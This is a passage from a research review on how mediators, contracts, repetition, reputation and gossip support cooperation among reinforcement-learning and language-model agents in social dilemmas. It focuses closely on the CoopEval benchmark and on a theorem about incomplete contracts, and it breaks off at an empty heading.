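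The agents need no binding device, but nothing holds them to cooperation once it no longer benefits them. The games of Weis and colleagues always end after 100 rounds, and a learner that can count the rounds precisely has a reason to defect throughout because it knows which round is last. Weis and colleagues rely on their networks being too small for this to matter. A commitment that covers the whole game would also bind the agents in the last round.

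## Who is reciprocating, and did it emerge?

A designer who builds a reciprocal rule into an agent must choose that rule. Ivanov and colleagues claim that their method avoids this choice because reciprocity emerges from incentive compatibility. Whether they are right depends on whose behaviour has to be reciprocal and on how much the designer may supply before the reciprocity no longer counts as emergent.

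### The case for emergence

Nothing in the agents' training favours cooperation, because each agent learns only from its own reward and may refuse the mediator. No rule required the naive mediator to make its cooperation conditional, but in the prisoner's dilemma it learned to cooperate only when both agents committed.

In the three-agent public goods game, the constrained mediator learned to contribute about three-quarters of the time when one agent stays out, although no designer specified this probability. Ivanov and colleagues were surprised at how precisely it learned this. They attribute the precision to the agents, which tried to exploit the mediator as soon as it strayed from the right value and so pushed it back. The agents' self-interest therefore helped set the degree of reciprocity.

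The method also assumes little about how the agents learn. They only have to become more likely to take actions that benefit them, whereas LOLA assumes that the partner follows a particular learning rule.

### The agents do not reciprocate

With the naive mediator present, the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma themselves chose Cooperate with probabilities of 0.006 and 0.003. They learned to commit, but remained as unlikely as before to cooperate on their own.

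The agents could not have reciprocated in this game. Each agent's networks received the same constant input every time, so the agent had no information about its partner to respond to. The mediator's network received the list of agents that had committed, so all the conditional behaviour was in the mediator.

The agents had only one mediator to choose from, and they would have committed just as readily to any other device that gave them as much reward. In the example of Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, the divorcing spouses who hire flexible lawyers could have hired tough ones. This difference weakens the argument that an agent reciprocates by choosing a mediator that does.

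The mediator also cooperates only with agents that commit, whereas a reciprocator would cooperate with any agent that cooperates. If one agent commits and the other cooperates without committing, the mediator defects on behalf of its member, who gets 7, while the cooperator gets −5. Letting the mediator see what outsiders do would not change this, because in a single round its member earns more if the mediator defects.

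In the Markov Commitment Game, by contrast, the agents themselves learned the conditional behaviour, refusing one-sided plans that would leave them worse off. But Zhu and colleagues' agents also accepted one-sided plans in their own favour, which a true reciprocator would turn down. They learned to avoid exploitation but not to return favours, and that was enough to make proposing cooperation worthwhile.

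### What the designer supplied

The naive mediator's seemingly neutral objective produces the result because it counts only the rewards of members. Suppose the designer had told the mediator to maximise the total reward of all the agents, whether or not they had committed. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating on behalf of a lone member lowers that member's reward by 5 and raises the outsider's by 7. The total rises by 2, so this mediator would cooperate. Committing would then mean always cooperating, and defection would be dominant again. The naive mediator learned its conditional rule, but its objective determined which rule it would learn.

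Lin and colleagues also use "emergent" loosely when they describe the meaning of the ratings in their game, since the other agents' fixed rules had already set that meaning.

Ivanov and colleagues also kept the agents' networks separate to avoid what they call "hardwired reciprocity". But in the one-round public goods games, their mediator applied a single policy to all coalition members, so none could exploit another. This reintroduced hardwired reciprocity within the coalition.

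### Reward mixing inside the mediator

The constrained mediator needed more from its designers, who added the IC and E constraints. Ivanov and colleagues themselves point out that the resulting loss is the policy gradient, with its sign reversed, for a mixture of rewards. Grouped by agent, the mixture for member $i$ of coalition $C$ is

$$(1+\lambda^{ic}_i)\,r_i+\sum_{j\in C,\;j\neq i} r_j-\sum_{j\notin C}\lambda^{e}_j\,r_j .$$

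The mediator gives every member's reward a weight of at least 1 and every outsider's a negative weight. It therefore still uses reward sharing, which it was supposed to make unnecessary, but the sign of the weight on an agent's reward now depends on whether that agent has committed.

That dependence is enough to produce the reciprocal policy. In the public goods game with three agents and a multiplier of 2, contributing for a member lowers that member's reward by 1/3 and raises each other agent's by 2/3. If $\lambda^{ic}$ is close to 0, contributing changes the mixed reward as follows:

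| | One member | Two members | Three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive mediator ($\lambda^{e}=0$)** | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| **Constrained mediator ($\lambda^{e}=1/2$)** | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A mediator that puts a weight of −1/2 on outsiders keeps the unit of a lone member, contributes when every agent has joined, and is indifferent when all but one have joined.

Training, rather than the designer, sets these weights by adjusting them until the constraints hold, which is a fair answer to the objection that they are arbitrary. But the designer wrote the constraints, and the signs of the weights follow from them.

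Ivanov and colleagues can still reply that the method does not make the agents care about one another. In their view, blending agents' interests makes the setting more cooperative, but not the agents themselves. Here, the mixture of rewards governs only a device that each agent can refuse. This matters where designers cannot set the agents' preferences. For example, somebody could offer car passengers an optional routing service that weighs everyone's delays.

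Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the line is not always clear, since one could describe an agent's built-in concern for others as a payment from a third party with the same effect on its behaviour. They suggest that once these rewards count as payments, the natural question is how small they can be while agents still cooperate.

Their reply successfully defends the agents' independence but does not show that the reciprocity emerged. The agents' willingness to commit emerged from their own rewards, but the mediator's reciprocity was largely designed, with training setting its exact degree.

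### Punishment or withheld cooperation?

Ivanov and colleagues stress that their loss "does not mean that the agents outside the coalition are punished". Yet in their results for larger groups, they credit the mediator with "a reciprocal policy that punishes free-riding".

Each description is right relative to a different baseline. In the three-agent game, an outsider facing the ideal constrained mediator gets 1, compared with 0 without a mediator, so the coalition is only giving the outsider less than it could. But the two members each earn 1/4 instead of 1/3, so together they give up 1/6 to lower the outsider's payoff by 1/3, which economists usually call costly punishment.

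Members lose more as the group grows. With ten agents and the same multiplier, nine members would earn 0.8 each by always contributing, and the outsider would earn 1.8. To reduce the outsider's payoff to 1, the mediator has to contribute with probability 5/9, which leaves each member with about 0.44. The members lose 3.2 in total to reduce one free-rider's payoff by 0.8. "Cooperating less often" describes what the mediator does but omits that the members give up some of their own payoff to deter free-riding.

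### An agent that imagines changing places

Whether a method alters the agents' rewards can be surprisingly hard to say. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train agents that observe only their own rewards. Each agent learns its expected return $Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)$ from its own action and its partner's, along with a model that predicts the partner's response $\hat a_j$ to each action it might take. It then chooses actions using

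$$Q_i^C=Q_i(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha\,Q_i(s,\hat a_j,a_i).$$

The second term is what the agent would expect to receive if the two swapped places. In a symmetric game, this is an estimate of the partner's return. In the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 5 and raises the partner's by 7, cooperating changes the sum by $7\alpha-5$ if the partner's predicted response stays the same. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when $\alpha$ exceeds 5/7, the same relative weight on the partner's reward that ordinary reward sharing requires.

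The agent also learns a second policy, trained with a minus sign in front of the imagined return. It switches between the two policies according to a running measure of how cooperative its partner has been. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent, by switching at the right times, got standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The method is limited to two players with the same actions, though their payoffs can differ in size.

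They say that they do not modify the reward function, which is literally true. But they also say that the agent can be seen as maximising an approximation of social welfare, so its policy pursues more than its own reward, even though that is the only reward it observes. The design also resembles the constrained mediator's, with a positive weight on the other agent's return when it cooperates and a negative one when it does not. It is more useful to ask what a policy maximises than what reward the agent receives, because the reward signal alone would not distinguish this agent from a selfish one.

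### Four criteria

"Emergent reciprocity" combines several properties that do not always occur together, so it is better to check them separately:

- **Conditional behaviour.** Somebody cooperates more with those who cooperate than with those who do not. The response also has to come soon enough to teach the partner something, which is why Eccles and colleagues required their imitators to respond within a single episode.
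- **Stability.** No agent can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs.
- **Unaltered objectives.** Each agent's policy maximises only its own reward from the game.
- **Persistence.** Cooperation continues after the designer removes the device, the added reward or the specially supplied partners.

Here is how the main methods do:

| | Conditional behaviour | Stability | Unaltered objectives | Persistence |
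|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mediator** | Yes, in the mediator | Mostly, in one-round games | Yes for agents, no for the mediator | Untested, unlikely in one round |
| **Markov Commitment Game** | Partly, in the agents | Yes, in the prisoner's dilemma | Yes, without the added term for others' losses | No |
| **Contracts** | No, cooperation becomes dominant | Yes, in theory | No, but agents agree to the payments | Untested, unlikely in one round |
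| **Random preferences in training** | Yes | Untested under further selfish training | No in training, yes in the test | Yes, in frozen agents |
| **Approximate Markov tit-for-tat** | Yes, by a written rule | Yes, against a selfish learner in Coins | No, it uses policies trained on total reward | Nothing to remove |
| **Matching niceness** | Yes, in the imitators | Not shown for the imitators | No for the imitators | No |
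| **Reciprocal Q-augmentation** | Yes, by a switching rule | Not shown | No | Nothing to remove |
| **LOLA** | Yes | Partly, with no proof | Yes | Nothing to remove |
| **Training against varied partners** | Yes | Partly, as some pairs relapsed | Yes | Untested after training |
| **Reciprocity gradient** | Yes | The learner responds well to fixed partners | Yes | Untested without those partners |

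LOLA is the strongest candidate for emergent reciprocity by these criteria, even though it requires substantial knowledge or assumptions about how its partner learns. However, the criteria do not measure usefulness, and LOLA does not help in a single round.

### Taking the device away

The most direct experiment is to train agents with a mediator, then remove it and let them continue learning. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) did this with a planner instead of a mediator. The planner gave two learners extra rewards and penalties for 4,000 episodes and was then switched off for another 4,000.

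They used three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays whatever the partner does. In Chicken, it pays only against a cooperator. In Stag Hunt, it pays only against a defector, so mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. These are the average probabilities of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
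| **With the planner** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **After switching it off** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Without the planner, cooperation survived fully only in Stag Hunt. It collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, even though the planner had been paying out less and less. Once defection was rare, the planner had few defectors to penalise, but the prospect of a penalty still kept the agents cooperating. A mechanism that pays out little may therefore still be necessary.

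The same would almost certainly happen to the one-round mediator. If the experimenters removed Commit and rescaled the agents' remaining probabilities, the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma would at first cooperate about 15% and 9% of the time, and further training would lower those figures. But neither these agents nor Baumann and colleagues' learners could remember what a partner had done, so this would not be a fair test of whether agents can learn reciprocity from a mediator. A better test would use a repeated game and agents with memory, and compare agents trained with a mediator to agents that never had one. If only the first group continued to cooperate after the mediator was removed, and did so conditionally, they would have learned something from the mediator that they could use without it.

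### Swapping the partners

Baker's test for reciprocity, which used fixed partners, could be adapted to a mediator with three such partners: an agent that always commits, one that always defects, and one that cooperates but never commits. The third is the most informative because the naive mediator should defect against it, which would confirm that the mediator rewards membership rather than cooperation.

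Experimenters should also tell the agents what each partner has done, then swap their partners. An agent that commits equally often with every partner is leaving all the reciprocity to the mediator. If it commits less often with partners that have refused in the past, the agent is now doing some of the conditional behaviour itself.

### Choosing among mediators

The third experiment would test the objection that the designer chose the mediator's goal. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma could commit to either of two mediators. One maximises the reward of its own members, so it cooperates only if both agents have joined it. The other maximises the total reward of both agents, so it always cooperates for its members. An agent gets at least 5 more reward with the first mediator, whatever its partner does. If learners chose the first mediator, they would have selected the conditional rule over the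 unconditional one out of self-interest.

The choice would be harder in games where the agents have different roles. In the prisoner's dilemma with the Sacrifice action, a mediator that always chooses mutual cooperation gives both agents 2. One that mixes in Sacrifice half the time gives the first agent 3.5 and the second agent 1. Neither mediator leaves either agent worse off than mutual defection, but the agents would disagree about which to use, and somebody would have to decide how to settle the disagreement.

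*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this experiment. Several language-model agents each propose a mediator, vote for all the proposals they approve of, and play under the winner, so the agents choose the mediator's policy themselves. But language models may already know a good solution from their training text, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity partly explains why their models do best in the prisoner's dilemma. Learners that start without such knowledge would have to discover which mediator is worth choosing, and no experiment has yet let them choose one.

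## Do language-model agents choose mediators and contracts?

A language-model agent can read a description of a mediator or a contract and decide whether to accept it without trial and error. CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, uses this ability to compare repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts, testing the same models in the same games under each mechanism. It was the first to test mediators with language models.

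### The games and the baseline

The benchmark has four games, each chosen to test something different:

| | Cooperating means | Each gets if all cooperate | Each gets if all defect | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Giving up 1 so that the other gains 2 | 2 | 1 | The simplest case |
| **Public goods, three agents, multiplier 1.5** | Contributing one unit | 1.5 | 1 | Several partners at once |
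| **Traveller's dilemma** | Naming the highest number | 5 | 2 | Several steps of reasoning |
| **Trust game** | Investing, or sharing the returns | 10 | 4 | Different roles |

In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who name 5 get 5 each, but either could get 6 by naming 4 instead. Repeating this reasoning leads both players to name 2.

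In the trust game, the first player chooses whether to invest, and the second, without seeing that choice, chooses whether to share the returns. Only the second player always gains by defecting. The first does better by investing if the second will share, so it has to predict what the second will do.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1. They ran every match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

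In a single round with no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

### Proposing, voting and committing

Under repetition, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after every round and see the last three rounds. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner earns a higher payoff than defecting if that probability is above 1/2, so the models had ample reason to cooperate. Under reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round. One version shows the agent its partner's recent games, and another also shows the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

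Mediators and contracts apply to a single round, and the agents design them:

1. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract. A mediator is a short list that gives, for each possible number of committed agents, the action it will take for all of them. A contract gives a whole number for each action, which is what an agent taking that action receives from the others or pays to them.
2. Each agent votes for every proposal it approves of. The one with the most votes wins, and a random draw breaks ties.
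3. Each agent reads the winning proposal and decides whether to commit. A contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the conditional mediator from the earlier sections works, and so does a contract that makes any defector pay 2 to the other player.

Ivanov and colleagues trained their mediator to maximise its coalition's welfare, and their agents had to learn its behaviour from experience. In CoopEval, the mediator's policy is public and fixed before anyone commits. Self-interested agents propose and vote on that policy, and there is no other pressure towards a good one. Their role in choosing it partly answers the objection that the designer chose the reciprocal rule. But the prompt asks them to specify the mediator's action for each number of committed agents, so the designer still decided that the policy could depend on how many agents commit.

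CoopEval's mediators also can't randomise, so none could contribute with probability 0.75 as the constrained mediator did. This doesn't matter with a multiplier of 1.5, because two contributors get back 1 each, the same as if they had kept their units. If the third agent refuses, a mediator can stop contributing without lowering its members' payoffs, so CoopEval leaves out the conflict between deterring free-riders and serving members that the constrained mediator was built to handle.

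### Commitments did best, but not everywhere

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediators and contracts can all support full cooperation in equilibrium in these games. Universal defection remains an equilibrium in each case, so the proofs don't establish which mechanism will work best. In practice, the mechanisms differed greatly. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are rescaled from the reported payoffs.

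| | All games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| **Fuller reputation** | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

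In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, these scores equal the share of cooperative actions. Mediators and contracts scored only slightly higher than repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Most of their overall lead comes from the traveller's dilemma and, for contracts, the public goods game.

Repetition had the highest average score in the trust game, but that score doesn't show whether second players reciprocated. The two players' total is 20 whenever the first invests, whether or not the second shares, so the average shows only how often first players invested.

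The models also differed in how well they did under each mechanism:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| **Repetition** | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| **Reputation** | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| **Fuller reputation** | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
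| **Mediators** | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| **Contracts** | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

The four stronger models all did better with mediators than with repetition, and three of them also did better with contracts. A score above 1 means a model collected payments on top of its share of the gains from cooperation. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", made some of these payments. In the public goods game with contracts, it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. An efficient contract can therefore be a bad deal for an agent that signs it.

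### Bad proposals and refusals

Most of the proposed mediators made universal commitment an equilibrium with a cooperative result. The rate was 80–89% in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's designs often failed in those last two games, as did Qwen's in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

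In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder because a contract sets one payment per action, even though the players have different roles. Claude's contracts worked 83% of the time in that game, and the other models' worked between 50% and 67% of the time.

Voting filtered out many bad designs. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, so a group needed only one member who could write a good proposal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which has agents bargain over the terms, found that agents perform poorly when their positions are unequal. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), agents negotiating longer contracts in ordinary language did worse than a simple rule of making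 gradual concessions. CoopEval's contracts are much easier to write, since they consist of two to four numbers, and the software enforces them.

Even when a good mediator had won, GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't commit to it, which is the main reason contracts did better than mediators overall. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that committing was its best action but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". It earned about half as much with mediators as with repetition.

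Misunderstanding of the rules seems to explain little of this. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' stated reasons, and it almost never classified them as confusion about the rules. But this classification would miss a model that misunderstood the rules without expressing confusion.

Contracts can also complicate a game unnecessarily. Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and yields a payoff of 5. The average payoff was 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators and at least 4.8 with repetition or reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen gained little or nothing from contracts.

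### Selection for individual payoff

The averages so far give all six models equal weight, but users may abandon models that earn less. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and over 1,000 steps the shares of models that earn more than average grow while the others shrink.

Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, died out. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to 1.00 with either mediators or contracts. The method doesn't work for reputation, where partners keep changing. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen began as the second-best earner and finished second-worst, because it did well only while weaker partners remained.

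After selection, then, commitments had almost no advantage over repetition. Their benefit lay in mixed populations, where some agents play badly.

The simulation only reweights payoffs that the researchers had already collected from six fixed models, so no model changes how it plays and no new way of exploiting a mechanism can appear. In the research agenda *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde plans to run tests with deceptive opponents, and to test whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones and whether mechanisms help agents collude against outsiders. Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", which would list what a mechanism requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests.

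### Why reputation did badly

When partners changed every round, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.32, and giving agents the fuller histories lowered it to 0.23. Agents usually punished defection, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had defected in its last round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected in 50–100% of first rounds, which gave many agents a bad record from the start.

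Cooperation also tended to be higher when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler histories, the average payoff was 1.54 with a continuation probability of 0.7 and 1.32 with 0.9. If agents had been cooperating to protect their reputations, they should have cooperated more when another round was more likely.

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and how to respond. An agent can read the new payoffs directly from a contract but has to interpret a history. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), reasoning models did well when the best move was analytically obvious but struggled to infer and adapt to an opponent's strategy, which supports this explanation.

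### Gossip

CoopEval's agents had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, gave agents a way to do this by letting them gossip. In their donation game, no pair meets twice. After each meeting, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. All the agents are self-interested, and a recipient may lie.

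In a game with no fixed end, six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip, and the other two cooperated 8% and 36% of the time. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%. DeepSeek-V3.1's cooperation rose from 0% to 94% without reasoning and to 100% with it. When the game had a known last round, reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip, as theory predicts, while some non-reasoning models kept cooperating even though this lowered their own payoffs.

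Agents gradually stopped helping a newcomer that always defected. Most models earned more than a pair of defectors who praised each other and slandered everyone else. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant good.

These results suggest that CoopEval's low scores reflect how it presents reputations more than reputation itself. They don't show that gossip is as good as a contract, because the gossip experiments used a different game, gave the future much more weight, and reported each model separately, whereas CoopEval mixed strong and weak models.

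### Similarity

Two agents might also cooperate because each expects the other to think the same way. Suppose both players in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting. If it believes that the other would make the same switch with probability $b$, it expects

$$b\cdot 1+(1-b)\cdot 3=3-2b,$$

which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation when $b$ is above 1/2. The argument is controversial because it treats an agent's choice as evidence about its partner's. An agent that counts only what its choice causes would still defect. Neither agent binds itself or responds to what the other has done, so this is neither commitment nor reciprocity.

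In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and it never cooperated at the highest scores.

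What the score measured made little difference. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models also overrated their similarity to others when judging from the others' explanations. A false score could therefore lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that defects.

When Kundu and colleagues used measured similarities, the result depended heavily on the measure. Comparing answers to moral questions recovered 73% of the possible gain from cooperation, while comparing answers to very hard exam questions recovered 2%. They rank the better versions just above mediators, but they seem to be comparing scores from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, mediators recovered 83% and repetition 77%, so the moral measure would rank fourth, behind contracts as well. Similarity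 also increased cooperation much less in the public goods game, which has more than two players.

### Choosing from a prompt

CoopEval's agents don't learn to commit the way Ivanov and colleagues' agents did. Their parameters never change, and they play only one round with a mediator or contract, so they get no feedback before deciding. Whatever they know about commitments comes from earlier training.

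Repetition lets agents learn within a game, as Weis and colleagues' agents do through in-context learning. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models noticed within a few rounds when a partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma changed strategy, though they adapted less well than people. CoopEval therefore partly compares the ability to work out a good choice from a description with the ability to adjust to a partner over time. Its results show that capable models can choose suitable commitments when given a description.

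The models may also have recognised the games. The games had neutral labels to prevent this, but in a sample of reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini still identifies "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often named a disguised board game after reading only its rules.

Language models may play famous games well by recognizing them rather than reasoning about them. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games and a sharp drop on newly generated ones, so good play in a famous game is weak evidence that a model has a general method. Models can learn a more general method, since fine-tuning on small generated games raised the success rate on larger ones from 2% to 61%.

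*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models do reason in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its evidence is that games against other language models produce new situations, that each model has its own style, and that the models' explanations change in response to patterns in an opponent's play. The first and third points give the claim some support. Distinct styles are weak evidence, since *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* also found them and attributed them to differences in how developers had trained the models.

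The models in CoopEval had to write a mediator or contract to fit each game, and most of their designs worked, which is some evidence against pure recall. But the right design in these games is short and follows a standard pattern, so the models could still have recalled it. A harder test would use newly generated payoffs and include games in which a mediator can deter free-riders only by making its members worse off.

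## When commitments are incomplete, costly or weakly enforced

Unlike real agreements, CoopEval's mediators and contracts cover every action in the game, cost nothing to arrange and always take effect without anyone having to enforce them. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that even if gaps were the only problem with real agreements, no realistic set of rules could make up for them, and that designers must therefore also build concern for others into the agents.

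### What a contract cannot mention

Their argument adapts the economic theory of incomplete contracts. The world is in one of a finite number of states, each with a known probability. The language used to write contracts groups these states into cells, and a rule must treat all the states in a cell alike. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions gives the highest social welfare in every state it contains.

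In one of their test games, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. The fish they leave multiply by 1.5 in a poor month and by 2.5 in a good one. If the lake starts full, they can take 33 tons in a poor month or 60 in a good one, and it will be full again the next month. A contract that can't refer to the growth rate has to set the same limit for both, so the agents either catch less than they could in good months or deplete the lake in poor ones.

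Let $W^*(\omega)$ be the highest possible welfare in state $\omega$, and let $\overline W(M,\omega)$ be the welfare of the best Nash equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under a mechanism $M$, which may include payments, fines, restrictions and advice. The cooperation gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta(M)=\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W^*(\omega)-\overline W(M,\omega)\big].$$

Huang and colleagues assume that under every available mechanism, there is at least one possible state in which no welfare-maximising combination of actions is an equilibrium. They then prove that

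$$\Delta(M)\ \ge\ p_{\min}\,\gamma\ >\ 0,$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely state and $\gamma$ is the smallest amount of welfare that any suboptimal combination loses.

The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that the best outcome is sometimes not an equilibrium. In those cases, even the best equilibrium doesn't achieve the best outcome. It is harder to establish when the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues give two sufficient conditions for games in which defection is dominant. One is that somebody can defect without leaving any evidence, so no payment can depend on it. The other is that the gain from defecting exceeds the largest penalty the mechanism can impose. They accept that the theorem fails if contracts can cover everything, or if payments are unlimited and depend on the right outcome, but they consider such contracts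 unrealistic.

In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that people who can't describe future states may still be able to foresee what those states will be worth to them. If they can also bind themselves not to renegotiate, they can write the contract in terms of payoffs and lose nothing. Other economists have replied that real people can't foresee that much or rule out renegotiation.

### How concern for others closes the gap

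Huang and colleagues model a prosocial agent as one that maximises its own payoff plus $\lambda$ times social welfare. In Ivanov and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 5 and raises the total payoff by 2, so a prosocial agent prefers to cooperate when $\lambda$ is above 2.5. At $\lambda = 2.5$, the agent gives its partner's payoff 5/7 of the weight it gives its own, which is also the threshold for cooperation under ordinary reward sharing.

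If $\lambda$ is high enough, the best outcome in each state becomes an equilibrium, even when a contract has to set the same terms for several states. This requires the agents to know which state they are in. If nobody can tell a good fishing month from a poor one in advance, generous agents will misjudge the catch, and a contract would have the same problem.

Huang and colleagues also prove that in a strict dilemma, every agent earns more when all cooperate than when all defect. This gives a whole population a reason to become prosocial, but not a single agent acting alone. They acknowledge that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones, and that in the fishing game one defector can make the fish stock collapse.

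### Hidden effort

Their main experiment adds a hidden choice to two-player games. Each agent cooperates or defects, which a contract can observe, and also chooses high or low effort, which it can't. Multiplying the payoffs in Ivanov and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma by six, to avoid fractions, and applying Huang and colleagues' formulas gives these payoffs when both agents cooperate:

| | High effort | Low effort |
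|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
| **Low effort** | 12, 7 | 6, 6 |

Suppose a contract forces both agents to cooperate, but no contract can penalise slacking. The total payoff is highest, at 20, when both work hard, but each agent would then gain 2 by slacking. In the best equilibrium, one agent works and the other slacks, for a total of 19, so the loss in this game is only 5% of the achievable welfare. Agents that can't settle who gets to slack will lose more. If each works with probability 1/3, which is also an equilibrium, the expected total is 16.

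The contract also reduces how prosocial the agents have to be. Working hard lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the total by 1 when its partner works hard, so a $\lambda$ above 2 is enough once the contract ensures cooperation. Without a contract, $\lambda$ has to be above 2.5.

Huang and colleagues tested five language models on 30 versions of the game, with three sets of instructions. Two agents running the same model could negotiate a contract, which either had no force or went to another model that turned it into enforceable code. These are the average percentages of games that ended in the single best outcome, in which both agents cooperate with high effort:

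| | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Told to maximise own payoff** | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| **Given no such goal** | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| **Told to maximise the total** | 99.5 | 100 | 99.9 |

Huang and colleagues report the difference of 61 percentage points between the top and bottom of the last column as the cooperation gap. When they removed the effort choice, the gap fell to 16 points, which was not statistically significant. Hidden effort therefore seems to cause most of the gap. But the measure counts a near miss as a complete failure. With enforced contracts, the selfish agents still earned 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, and 87% in the corresponding stag hunt. They also defected openly in 18% of their prisoner's dilemma choices, which a better contract could have prevented.

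The bottom row shows little more than that language models can follow an instruction to maximise a total. The middle row is more informative. Huang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from the models' play in the simpler game without contracts, and it was close to zero for four of the five. They conclude that those four would not close the gap unless somebody made them prosocial. Yet with a contract, the same models reached the best outcome in nearly nine games out of ten without being told to care about the total, and enforcement made no difference. A fixed $\lambda$ near zero can't explain this. The models may have just been keeping a promise, since at least one of the printed prompts tells them to honour their commitment.

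### Five agents and a lake

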